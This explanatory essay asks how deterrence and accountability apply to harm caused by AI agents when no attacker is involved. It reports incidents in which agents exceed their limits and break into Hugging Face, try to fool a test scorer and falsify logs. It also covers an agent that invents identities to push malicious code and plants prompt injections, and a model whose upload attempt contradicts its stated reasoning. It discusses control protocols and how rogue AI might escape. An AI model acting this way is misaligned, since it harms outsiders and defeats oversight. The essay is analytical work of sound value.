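# Retaliation and accountability for accidents caused by autonomous AI systems with no identifiable attacker

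## What counts as an accident with no attacker

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act in pursuit of a goal. It can run programs, send messages, move money and, if someone connects it to the right hardware, steer a vehicle or fire a weapon. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task. Its developer is the organisation that built and trained the underlying model, and one company may be both. Once the agent has its task, it chooses the steps, often many of them, and nobody approves each one. It may take steps that nobody wanted. In July 2026, agents that the US company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no one at OpenAI had told them to.

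An accident here is harm, or the crossing of a set limit, that an AI system causes and no person intended. Governments threaten retaliation, meaning harm to a party in answer to harm that they blame on it, in the hope of deterring attacks. These threats assume that somebody decides whether to attack, but nobody makes that decision in an accident.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident because no human being wanted it. Someone may still be at fault for an accident, such as a warehouse owner who had left the sprinklers off before a fire. An accident can also result from purposeful behaviour by an AI system, as it did in July, when the agents worked towards an aim for days.

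### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was both developer and operator. In early July it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure the most the models could do. It meant the agents to work alone and without open access to the internet. Their instructions allowed them to exploit one specified weakness per task and ruled out other approaches. Some tasks had no such solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

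On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and some of the agents reached the internet. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public web and passed them on. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's own servers. In under 13 hours, they expanded a single foothold into administrator-level access across several server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for internal services before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The company's technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all with names that suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related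 test.

For a week after the break-in, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company referred to an "attacker", could not name the model behind the agents, and said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to start an internal investigation. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI publicly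 disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it using more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the running text that a model produces as it works through a task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The unreleased research model powered around 95 per cent of the participants, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

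Hugging Face had only the traces of the agents' actions, and inferred from them that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how an agent got its answer and fail those that cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion and could have submitted their answers days earlier.

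This finding rests on better evidence than Hugging Face's inference, because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope, and it could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and the team used roughly $400,000 worth. There was so much material that the investigators left most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that those agents may have described the behaviour too charitably. OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a primary driver, alongside the agents' concern with the scorer. The two motives can coexist, and neither involves hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying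 to break things".

The word "accident" is harder to apply because the agents often registered what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found chains of thought in which agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical and then joined it, mostly reasoning that it would help the common effort. A few agents declined to take part. It is debatable whether such text amounts to knowledge or intention in the human sense. For retaliation and most of the law, though, the first question is whether any person or state was behind the attack, and according to the evidence from both companies, none was.

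OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The company took the affected server offline on 5 July and resumed the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nobody intended the intrusion, but several people could have made it less likely.

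### The British test

Two weeks later, a similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July it was running seven models through a security challenge on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents turned to the live internet and took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July a general security monitor detected unusual traffic leaving one of the machines, and staff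 shut the runs down within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that is not a failure rate for products. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off, a combination that ordinary customers do not get. In a number of runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent events. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent treated its targets as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional exercise. The test establishes that such conduct can occur without anyone asking for it, but how often it would occur elsewhere is unknown.

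### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined official terms for events of this kind in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document mainly lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI, which the agencies call "super intelligence" or SI, but its definitions are useful well beyond that purpose.

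An "SI control incident", or control incident, is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Only those that define the agent's task or keep humans able to oversee it count, whether they are explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

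This test does not require harm to an outsider, since the agencies state that the uninstructed actions may or may not affect an external party. OpenAI's record of the weeks before the intrusion includes examples of both a near miss and a control incident. On 8 May, an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server, which would fit the description of a near miss. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the same kind of server. That would already count as a control incident, although only OpenAI had been affected at that point.

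The word "implicit" also matters, because under a definition that recognised only written rules, an operator could escape the label by writing none. ExploitGym's instructions told agents which weakness to use, so the July agents broke an explicit limit. AISI's limit was implicit, since it had never told its agents to leave strangers on the internet alone. It had not been clear that trained models needed that instruction. The wider wording leaves it somewhat unclear where an implicit limit lies. The agencies also leave "significant" open, and name severity scores as a subject for future work.

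The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which NIST had already defined. A cybersecurity incident is, roughly, an event that unlawfully endangers information or a computer system, or that breaks the rules protecting them. The computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both or only one. Thieves who steal a password and empty a database cause a cybersecurity incident without an AI agent. An agent that makes a payment, contacts outsiders or moves a machine's physical parts without authorisation can cause a control incident in which nobody's computer is attacked.

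The July intrusion was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident with an unknown source for Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know that the incident had reached Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended. A victim's logs record what happened to its machines, but not whether anyone ordered it.

### Four cases that look alike from outside

In its first account, Hugging Face guessed that the intruder's model was either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It described the event as the "agentic attacker" scenario that its industry had been forecasting. This reading was wrong but reasonable given the evidence the company had. At least four different sequences of events could have left much the same traces.

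| Case | Who directed the harmful action | Attacker? | Status under the US definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a person uses an agent to attack | The operator | Yes, the operator | Instructed |
| Hijacking: an outsider takes control of someone else's agent | The outsider | Yes, the outsider | Instructed |
| Overreach: an agent exceeds its task | Nobody | No | Uninstructed; a control incident if significant |
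| Malfunction: an agent gets its task wrong | Nobody | No | A control incident only if the error breaks one of the operator's limits |

Hijacking is the case most likely to be misclassified. An outsider can plant hidden instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read (prompt injection), or tamper with a model in advance so that it misbehaves when given a signal. The agent's operator did not intend the resulting actions and may also be a victim. NIST, NSA and CISA still treat actions caused by either method as instructed, because somebody directed them. The harmful traffic comes from the operator's machines, so a victim who traces it only that far will blame the wrong party.

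Neither overreach nor malfunction involves an attacker. An overreaching agent pursues its assigned goal by means outside its limits, as the agents at OpenAI and AISI did, while a malfunctioning agent makes a mistake. In the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Such errors can cause harm even when the agent breaks no limit. For example, a purchasing agent authorized to order spare parts might order ten thousand when its operator needed ten. That is an accident in the sense used here, but hardly a control incident, because the agent stayed within its permissions.

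Some events could fit more than one row. During the July intrusion, many agents carried out assignments from other agents, and the investigators note that the agents may have taken these for instructions. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The US definition mentions two possible sources of direction, the operator and an adversary. Another agent with no person directing it is most naturally read as neither, so the action still counts as uninstructed.

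In a more awkward case from the British test, an agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that strangers' AI systems might find and execute them. If one had, its owner would have had an agent hijacked by an adversarial source. But anyone who traced the instructions back would have found another agent that no one had instructed. We therefore have to consider the whole chain of events, and the case has an attacker only if a person directed the harm at some point in that chain.

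### Punishment, denial and accountability

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. For example, a government might threaten sanctions or military strikes against anyone who attacks its power grid. Carrying out that threat is retaliation. The threat doesn't make an attack harder, so it works only if the person considering one knows of the threat, believes it, expects the victim to identify the attacker correctly, and cares about the punishment.

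Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed, because an attacker who expects to fail has little reason to try. Examples include locked doors, isolated networks, data backups and reviewers who read new code before accepting it, like the maintainer who turned down the agent's contribution in the British case. These measures can also stop someone who tries anyway.

Accountability is a party's duty to explain what happened, repair the harm and bear consequences. It can attach to people who meant no harm, such as the owner of a dog that bites or a factory whose chemicals leak, and it usually depends on what they controlled and how much care they took. OpenAI met part of this duty when it told Hugging Face what it had found, published a technical report and let outside investigators read its transcripts. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, accepted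 on the day of OpenAI's announcement that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports his remark, but leaves open whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement and who might be liable.

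## Why the threat of retaliation does not prevent accidents

The theory of deterrence by punishment took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of force. A state that is strong enough can use force to seize, hold or block something. It can also use force to hurt, which achieves its aim only if the fear of more pain changes somebody's behaviour. Schelling observed that the first use works on floods as well as on armies, but hurting requires a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose.

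Retaliation works only by influencing someone's choices, but stopping a runaway AI agent, like controlling a flood, does not require this. When Hugging Face shut the July agents out of its servers, and when AISI's staff ended the runs that had reached the live internet, the measures worked regardless of what the agents were pursuing.

### What a threat needs in order to work

In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) set out to combine threats and physical defences in a single theory of rational decisions. In Schaub's (2009) account, the adversary compares the expected value of defying a threat with that of complying, and deterrence succeeds when defiance is worth less. Denial reduces what the adversary would gain from defiance, while punishment increases what it would lose.

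For punishment, this comes down to a short calculation. Let G be what an attacker expects to gain, p the chance of punishment, and S the size of the punishment in the same units. The attacker holds back if

G < p × S.

If an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, a 10 per cent chance of punishment is too low to deter the attack, because the expected loss is only 10. A 30 per cent chance is enough, because it raises the expected loss to 30.

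This version assumes that nobody punishes those who hold back. Schelling treats that assurance as half of the threat: the target must believe that it can escape the pain by complying, or it has no reason to comply. Let q be the chance of punishment for a party that does not attack. Attacking is then worth G − p × S and holding back is worth −q × S, so the attacker holds back only if

G < (p − q) × S.

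If the punishment is equally likely either way, p − q is zero and no punishment is large enough to deter.

Deterrence by punishment works only if the decision-maker knows of the threat, can be caught, sees that the threat applies to the choice at hand, and is better off holding back than attacking. Schelling gives the example of a driver who claims the right of way at a junction by risking a collision. The driver hopes that the other one values his car, sees what is coming and is in control of his own vehicle. Schelling adds that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

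The July intrusion lacked most of this. Nobody at OpenAI weighed the gains of breaking into Hugging Face, so there was no calculation for a threat to change. Schelling says in another passage of his book, reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), that deterrence is about influencing an enemy's intentions, and OpenAI had no hostile intention to influence. Its staff did make decisions that mattered, such as letting the test continue despite warning signs. But a threat to punish anyone who attacked Hugging Face would not have affected those decisions, because the staff neither planned nor foresaw an attack and would have assumed they were already complying.

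Identifying who is responsible can be difficult after deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that satellites and nuclear forensics make a nuclear attacker unlikely to escape notice, but that AI could make other attacks, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, much harder to trace. An operator whose agent has caused an accident may be easier to find than an attacker, because it did not plan to hide and may come forward, as OpenAI did. Its willingness to come forward depends partly on what it expects to happen afterwards.

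### How much care a developer takes

Accidents are not deliberate, but people decide how much to spend on preventing them. Suppose a developer can spend 0, 2 or 5 on precautions before running an agent. With no spending, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent. Spending 2 cuts it to 4 per cent, and spending 5 cuts it to 3 per cent. An accident does 100 of harm to outsiders, and the developer bears none of that harm unless somebody makes it pay. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that the first precautions reduce the risk more than later ones.

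| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost, including expected harm | Developer's cost with no penalty | With a penalty of 10 | With a penalty of 100 | With a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4% | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 42 |
| 5 | 3% | 8 | 5 | 5.3 | 8 | 35 |

Spending 2 is best for everyone taken together, because the total cost is then 6. Spending 5 instead would cost 3 more and reduce expected harm by only 1.

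If a threat of retaliation applies only to deliberate attacks, a developer that never intended an attack expects no punishment, however careful or careless it is. It therefore spends nothing on preventing accidents, and would still spend nothing if the threatened retaliation were ten times larger.

A penalty for every accident does change the developer's choice. If the penalty is 100, equal to the harm, the developer's own costs match the total costs, so it spends 2 on safety. If the penalty is 10, spending nothing is cheapest. If it is 1,000, the developer spends 5, which is more than the extra safety is worth.

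Raising spending from 0 to 2 lowers the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points, so it pays off for the developer once the penalty exceeds about 33. Raising it from 2 to 5 costs another 3 and lowers the chance by only 1 more point, so it pays off only if the penalty exceeds 300. The penalty therefore does not have to be exact, since anything between those two figures produces the right choice here. But these thresholds apply to the penalty the developer expects to pay after an accident. If the developer thinks investigators will trace only one accident in ten back to it, a penalty of 100 counts as 10, and it spends nothing.

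### Threatening to retaliate for any harm

A government could respond to this arithmetic by threatening to retaliate for any serious harm done by a foreign AI system, whether or not anybody intended it. Developers and the states that host them would then have a reason to prevent accidents, and they could no longer hope to escape retaliation by claiming that an attack was an accident. There is some precedent for this in war. Schelling notes that when an enemy bombs a city "by design or by carelessness", the victim usually bombs one of the enemy's cities if it can, although he gives this as an example of revenge rather than good strategy.

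Threats can reduce carelessness, as the argument claims. In the example, a penalty of 100 for every accident leads the developer to more than halve its chance of having one. Strict liability in law, which applies however careful a party was, relies on the same effect. It is difficult to produce this effect through retaliation between states.

Retaliation often harms people who did not decide how much care to take. Trade sanctions hurt a whole economy, and a strike on a power station hurts whoever depends on it. Suppose a country loses 100 from retaliation, but the developer bears only 10 of that loss. The developer then spends nothing on care, just as it does with a penalty of 10, and the public bears most of the loss. Schelling describes how the bombing of London in 1940 similarly affected the public more than the person making decisions. The bombs terrified Londoners, but a few casualties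 were not going to change Churchill's decisions.

The best argument for threatening retaliation is that it might push a reluctant government to make its AI developers take more care. But the developers would then be responding to domestic rules or penalties, which a government can adopt without waiting for a foreign threat. The government would also have to know which developers were careless, and it would learn more about that from inspections than from foreign sanctions.

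Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more formal reason to care about who bears the harm. The paper models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, but if its system fails catastrophically, both players are ruined, so waiting doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistake. The loss from ruin has the same form whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two options. Both may therefore rush ahead even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

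Liability on only the player that deploys the system can close this region. In the two-player model, it must be at least twice the loss that ruin would cause each player, because both suffer it. Sharing the winner's prize can also close the region, by making second place less disastrous. Retaliation that hit two rivals alike would have the problem Tan describes if each expected the other to go ahead anyway. Holding back would not spare either of them, so p and q in the earlier formula would be nearly equal.

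Tan's result depends on strong assumptions, especially that the player in second place gets almost nothing. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which fear of a shared catastrophe can sustain cooperation if the expected loss exceeds the advantage of being first. That model is about whether to start racing, while Tan's is about players already in a race. A shared danger may therefore restrain governments before a race begins but lose its effect once they are in one.

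It is also hard to set the right level of retaliation. In the example, any penalty from 33 to 300 works, but a government would not know the limits for a real developer. It would have to estimate the harm, the cost of better precautions and how much those precautions would have helped, probably while the public was angry. A penalty that was too small would leave carelessness profitable, and one that was too large could stop useful work. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI both happened during tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. An organisation that faced ruinous punishment for any escape might run fewer such tests, and the public would then learn less about the models it used.

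Even a threat of exactly the right size would sometimes have to be carried out, because some accidents happen despite proper care. Schelling writes that successful threats are the ones that nobody has to carry out, as when a threat of war deters every attack and there is no war. In the example, a penalty of 100 leads the developer to take exactly the right amount of care, and it still has a 4 per cent chance of an accident. A hundred such developers would have four accidents on average, leading to four acts of retaliation against developers or countries that had done what the threat was meant to make them do. A fine in those cases only transfers money, but a cyberattack or a missile strike does new damage and may provoke a reply, particularly if the country it hits believes that it did nothing wrong.

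Finally, heavy punishment makes hiding an accident more attractive, because the developer saves more by hiding as the penalty grows. Suppose that the developer can also spend 1 on covering its tracks, so that investigators trace only one accident in ten back to it. With a penalty of 10, hiding is not worth the money. With a penalty of 100, the developer's cheapest option is to cover its tracks and take no care, which lowers its expected cost from 6 to 2. The chance of an accident goes back up to 10 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000, it spends 2 on care and 1 on hiding, and its expected cost falls from 35 to 7.

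When OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to it, so staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long. But if OpenAI had expected a foreign government to treat an admission as grounds for an attack, its lawyers would have had a much stronger argument for saying nothing.

These problems affect military or economic retaliation by a state more than penalties imposed by a court. A court can order the responsible company to pay, set the amount after hearing evidence, and reduce it if the company reported the accident promptly. State retaliation is poorly suited to doing any of these things.

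### Could a threat deter the AI system itself?

If no person chose the harmful act, a government might try to threaten the system that carried it out. Generous and colleagues doubt that this would work on a powerful AI outside human control. They write that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They expect such an AI, if it acts to preserve itself, to lack the incentives to respond this way. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might lose their effect once the system could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

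The claim that the threat of retaliation would not deter an autonomous AI system rests on reasoning, not experiments, and part of that reasoning suggests a threat could work. A system that acted to preserve itself would have something to lose, which Schelling says a threat requires. The more serious obstacle is the ability to make copies. Such a system would lose little if one copy were destroyed and others survived. The threat is therefore credible only if somebody can find and disable every copy, and anyone able to do that could stop the system without threatening it.

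For a threat to work, the system would also have to connect the warning with its own conduct. A purchasing agent that orders ten thousand parts instead of ten does not detect its mistake, so a warning about unauthorised orders would not stop it. The system's choices would also have to depend consistently on consequences beyond the current task, or a threat that worked on one run might fail on the next. Finally, complying would have to change what happened to the system. Many agents stop running when their task ends, however they behave, so a threat to switch them off gives them little reason to comply.

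The July intrusion is one piece of evidence about how agents respond to an expected penalty. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents expected the test's scorer to fail any agent that cheated, yet they broke in mainly to learn how to fool it. Failing a test is much milder than retaliation, and the text an agent produces may not show what caused its behaviour. Still, the expected penalty seems to have changed the agents' behaviour without making it safer, much as a large fine might lead a company to hide its accidents.

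Developers can penalise bad behaviour during training, but this is more like repairing a machine than threatening an enemy, because training changes the model directly, whether or not the model anticipates the penalty. The measures that Generous and colleagues recommend do not depend on threats either. They want researchers to study rogue AI in realistic conditions on a computer cut off from all networks. They also want governments to prepare specialist teams and equipment for a system that escapes control, and to stop putting methods for detecting such systems into published material that AI systems train on.

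### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a well-known deterrence proposal meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It argues that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage would make each state hesitate to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because any attack would bring a devastating reply.

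The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. If that failed, states could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical strikes, and in the worst case to wider hostilities. To limit escalation, the proposal asks states to tell each other what would trigger each step. They would also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

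Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They consider loss of control highly likely if people start one at full speed with existing safeguards. Losing control would be an accident in the sense used here, since the state running the project would want to keep it.

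MAIM is more likely than ordinary retaliation to prevent this kind of accident because it targets an earlier decision. It aims to deter a government from starting a project that might lead to loss of control, which no government would choose. The government can know about the threat before it decides, and its rivals can find a very large data centre. If rivals leave the government alone when it holds back, it has a reason to do so.

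For the same reason, MAIM does not address an accident that has already happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by saying that it "doesn't depend on retaliation". States would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If a system had already escaped and copied itself elsewhere, destroying the data centre where it started would not bring it back. If it was still running only there, a strike might stop it, but by brute force rather than by threat. MAIM also would not have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, which arose from tests of existing models rather than from a fully automated research programme.

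Hendrycks and Khoja also report several criticisms. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state which gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. This is a central objection, because a threat fails if a state is no better off complying with it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a determined rival. It could push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend resources on protection, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That reasonably defends sabotage as a way to slow a project down, but it concedes that deterrence might fail. A stronger answer would be that a state which holds back can keep its data centres and use them for less dangerous AI. That works only if its rivals can tell which kind of AI it is developing,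 and so depends heavily on the inspections.

Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits. They add that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. As evidence, they note that no rival has brought down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response. This is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. The example also concerns deliberate attacks, whereas a state trying to avoid an accidental loss of control may not know how close it is to one.

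Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which they think would provoke sabotage with or without their proposal. Hendrycks helped create the idea they are defending, and he edits the magazine that published their defense.

In *Against racing to AGI*, a more independent assessment, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose the race and prefer international cooperation. They think deterrence might give safety researchers more time, but probably won't work permanently. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train advanced models without the huge data centres that make good targets. If developers also learn to protect their projects against hacking and covert sabotage, missiles may become the only credible threat. A state could then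 fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there, and risk nuclear war.

The effect on loss of control is uncertain too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states in such a standoff might build AI systems to work against their rivals, which could encourage the systems to seek power. But slower development would leave more time to learn how to control them. They do not claim to know which effect would be larger, and they note that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war. They conclude that deterrence deserves further study, particularly if a catastrophe seems close and other protections are weak.

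The possibility of covert sabotage also makes accidents harder to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help a saboteur avoid notice. This unpredictability would also make an ordinary fault look suspicious. A government that expected its rivals to interfere with its AI projects might blame them when one of its own systems malfunctioned.

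## Mistaking an accident for an attack

A country that threatens to retaliate only against deliberate attacks has to work out which intrusions were deliberate. It must usually infer from logs, files and network addresses whether anyone intended anything, and if so, what. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate against people who did nothing hostile. They may see this as an unprovoked attack and hit back.

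### Inferring intent from traces

Bayes' rule is the standard method for this kind of inference. It starts from the odds of an attack before anyone looks at the evidence and adjusts them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack ÷ chance of the evidence in an accident).

Suppose that 10 of 100 similar intrusions are attacks and 90 are accidents, and that stolen passwords turn up in 60 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of accidents. Stolen passwords are three times as likely in an attack, but they will appear in 6 attacks and 18 accidents. The chance that an intrusion with stolen passwords is an attack is therefore 6 in 24, or 25 per cent. If 50 of the 100 intrusions were attacks, stolen passwords would appear in 30 attacks and 10 accidents, and the chance would be 75 per cent.

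Two competent investigators can therefore read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions if they start from different base rates. Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI agents, because few accidents are known and some of those are public only because the operators came forward. Hugging Face worked in an industry that had been forecasting attacks by AI agents, so in July it probably considered an attack likely from the start.

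Stolen credentials, days of persistent effort and attempts to hide used to suggest a determined human intruder, but they have also become weaker evidence of one. The July agents stole credentials and kept going for days without anyone directing them, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that they falsified logs to conceal their activity. If a trace is equally likely in an attack and an accident, the ratio in the formula is one and the odds don't change. The choice of target was more informative in July, because a spy or a thief would have had little reason to open only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the agents' own test.

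How sure a country should be before it retaliates depends on how much harm it would do by hitting an innocent party, compared with the good it would do by hitting the guilty one. If the harm is three times the good, retaliation is worthwhile on average only when the chance of guilt exceeds 75 per cent.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused Soviet early-warning satellites to give a false warning of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors.

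Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes what Petrov had to weigh before he reported the satellite warning as a false alarm. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner 25 days earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was expecting retaliation, so an attack was more likely than usual even before the alarm went off. But Petrov had been trained to expect that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, and the satellites had shown only a handful. The satellite system had also been on combat duty only since the previous year.

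Bayes' rule shows how one detail of a warning can outweigh the suspicion created by political tension. Suppose Petrov had initially thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely. If 2 per cent of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but 20 per cent of false alarms would show so few, then a false alarm was ten times as likely as an attack, and the chance of an attack was about 9 per cent. These percentages are invented for illustration, and Petrov had no real figures to use.

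Oxford Political Review credits Stanislav Petrov with averting nuclear war. Nobody can know whether he did, since his superiors would still have had to believe the missile warning and order a launch. But he was right to ask what a real attack would look like. His problem was easier than an AI accident in one way, because a short wait would have proved that no missiles were coming. An accident with an AI agent causes real damage, and somebody has to investigate to find out why it happened.

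### The Qwen model and the server in Beijing

Intent can stay unclear even when investigators have a copy of the model and can run it as often as they like. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that the model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* adds that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model inspected the machine it was running on and then tried to send the file.

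Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so the attempt failed. The company saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere says the attempted upload could be a harmless remnant of the model's training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting its developer, and that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which. Outside researchers favour the first explanation. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports their argument that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and that if those environments routinely saved files to the company's own servers, the model would have learned to do the same.

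The suspicious Beijing address is consistent with both explanations, so it hardly changes the odds. The content of the file is more useful. The model tried to send short placeholder text, which fits a habit left over from training better than theft, although a hidden mechanism might also begin by testing its connection. The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its action could be concealment, but reasoning text is not a reliable guide to what a model will do next. The training explanation is more likely overall, but it depends on an assumption about Alibaba's methods that only Alibaba can confirm, and the company had not commented when CNA reported the story.

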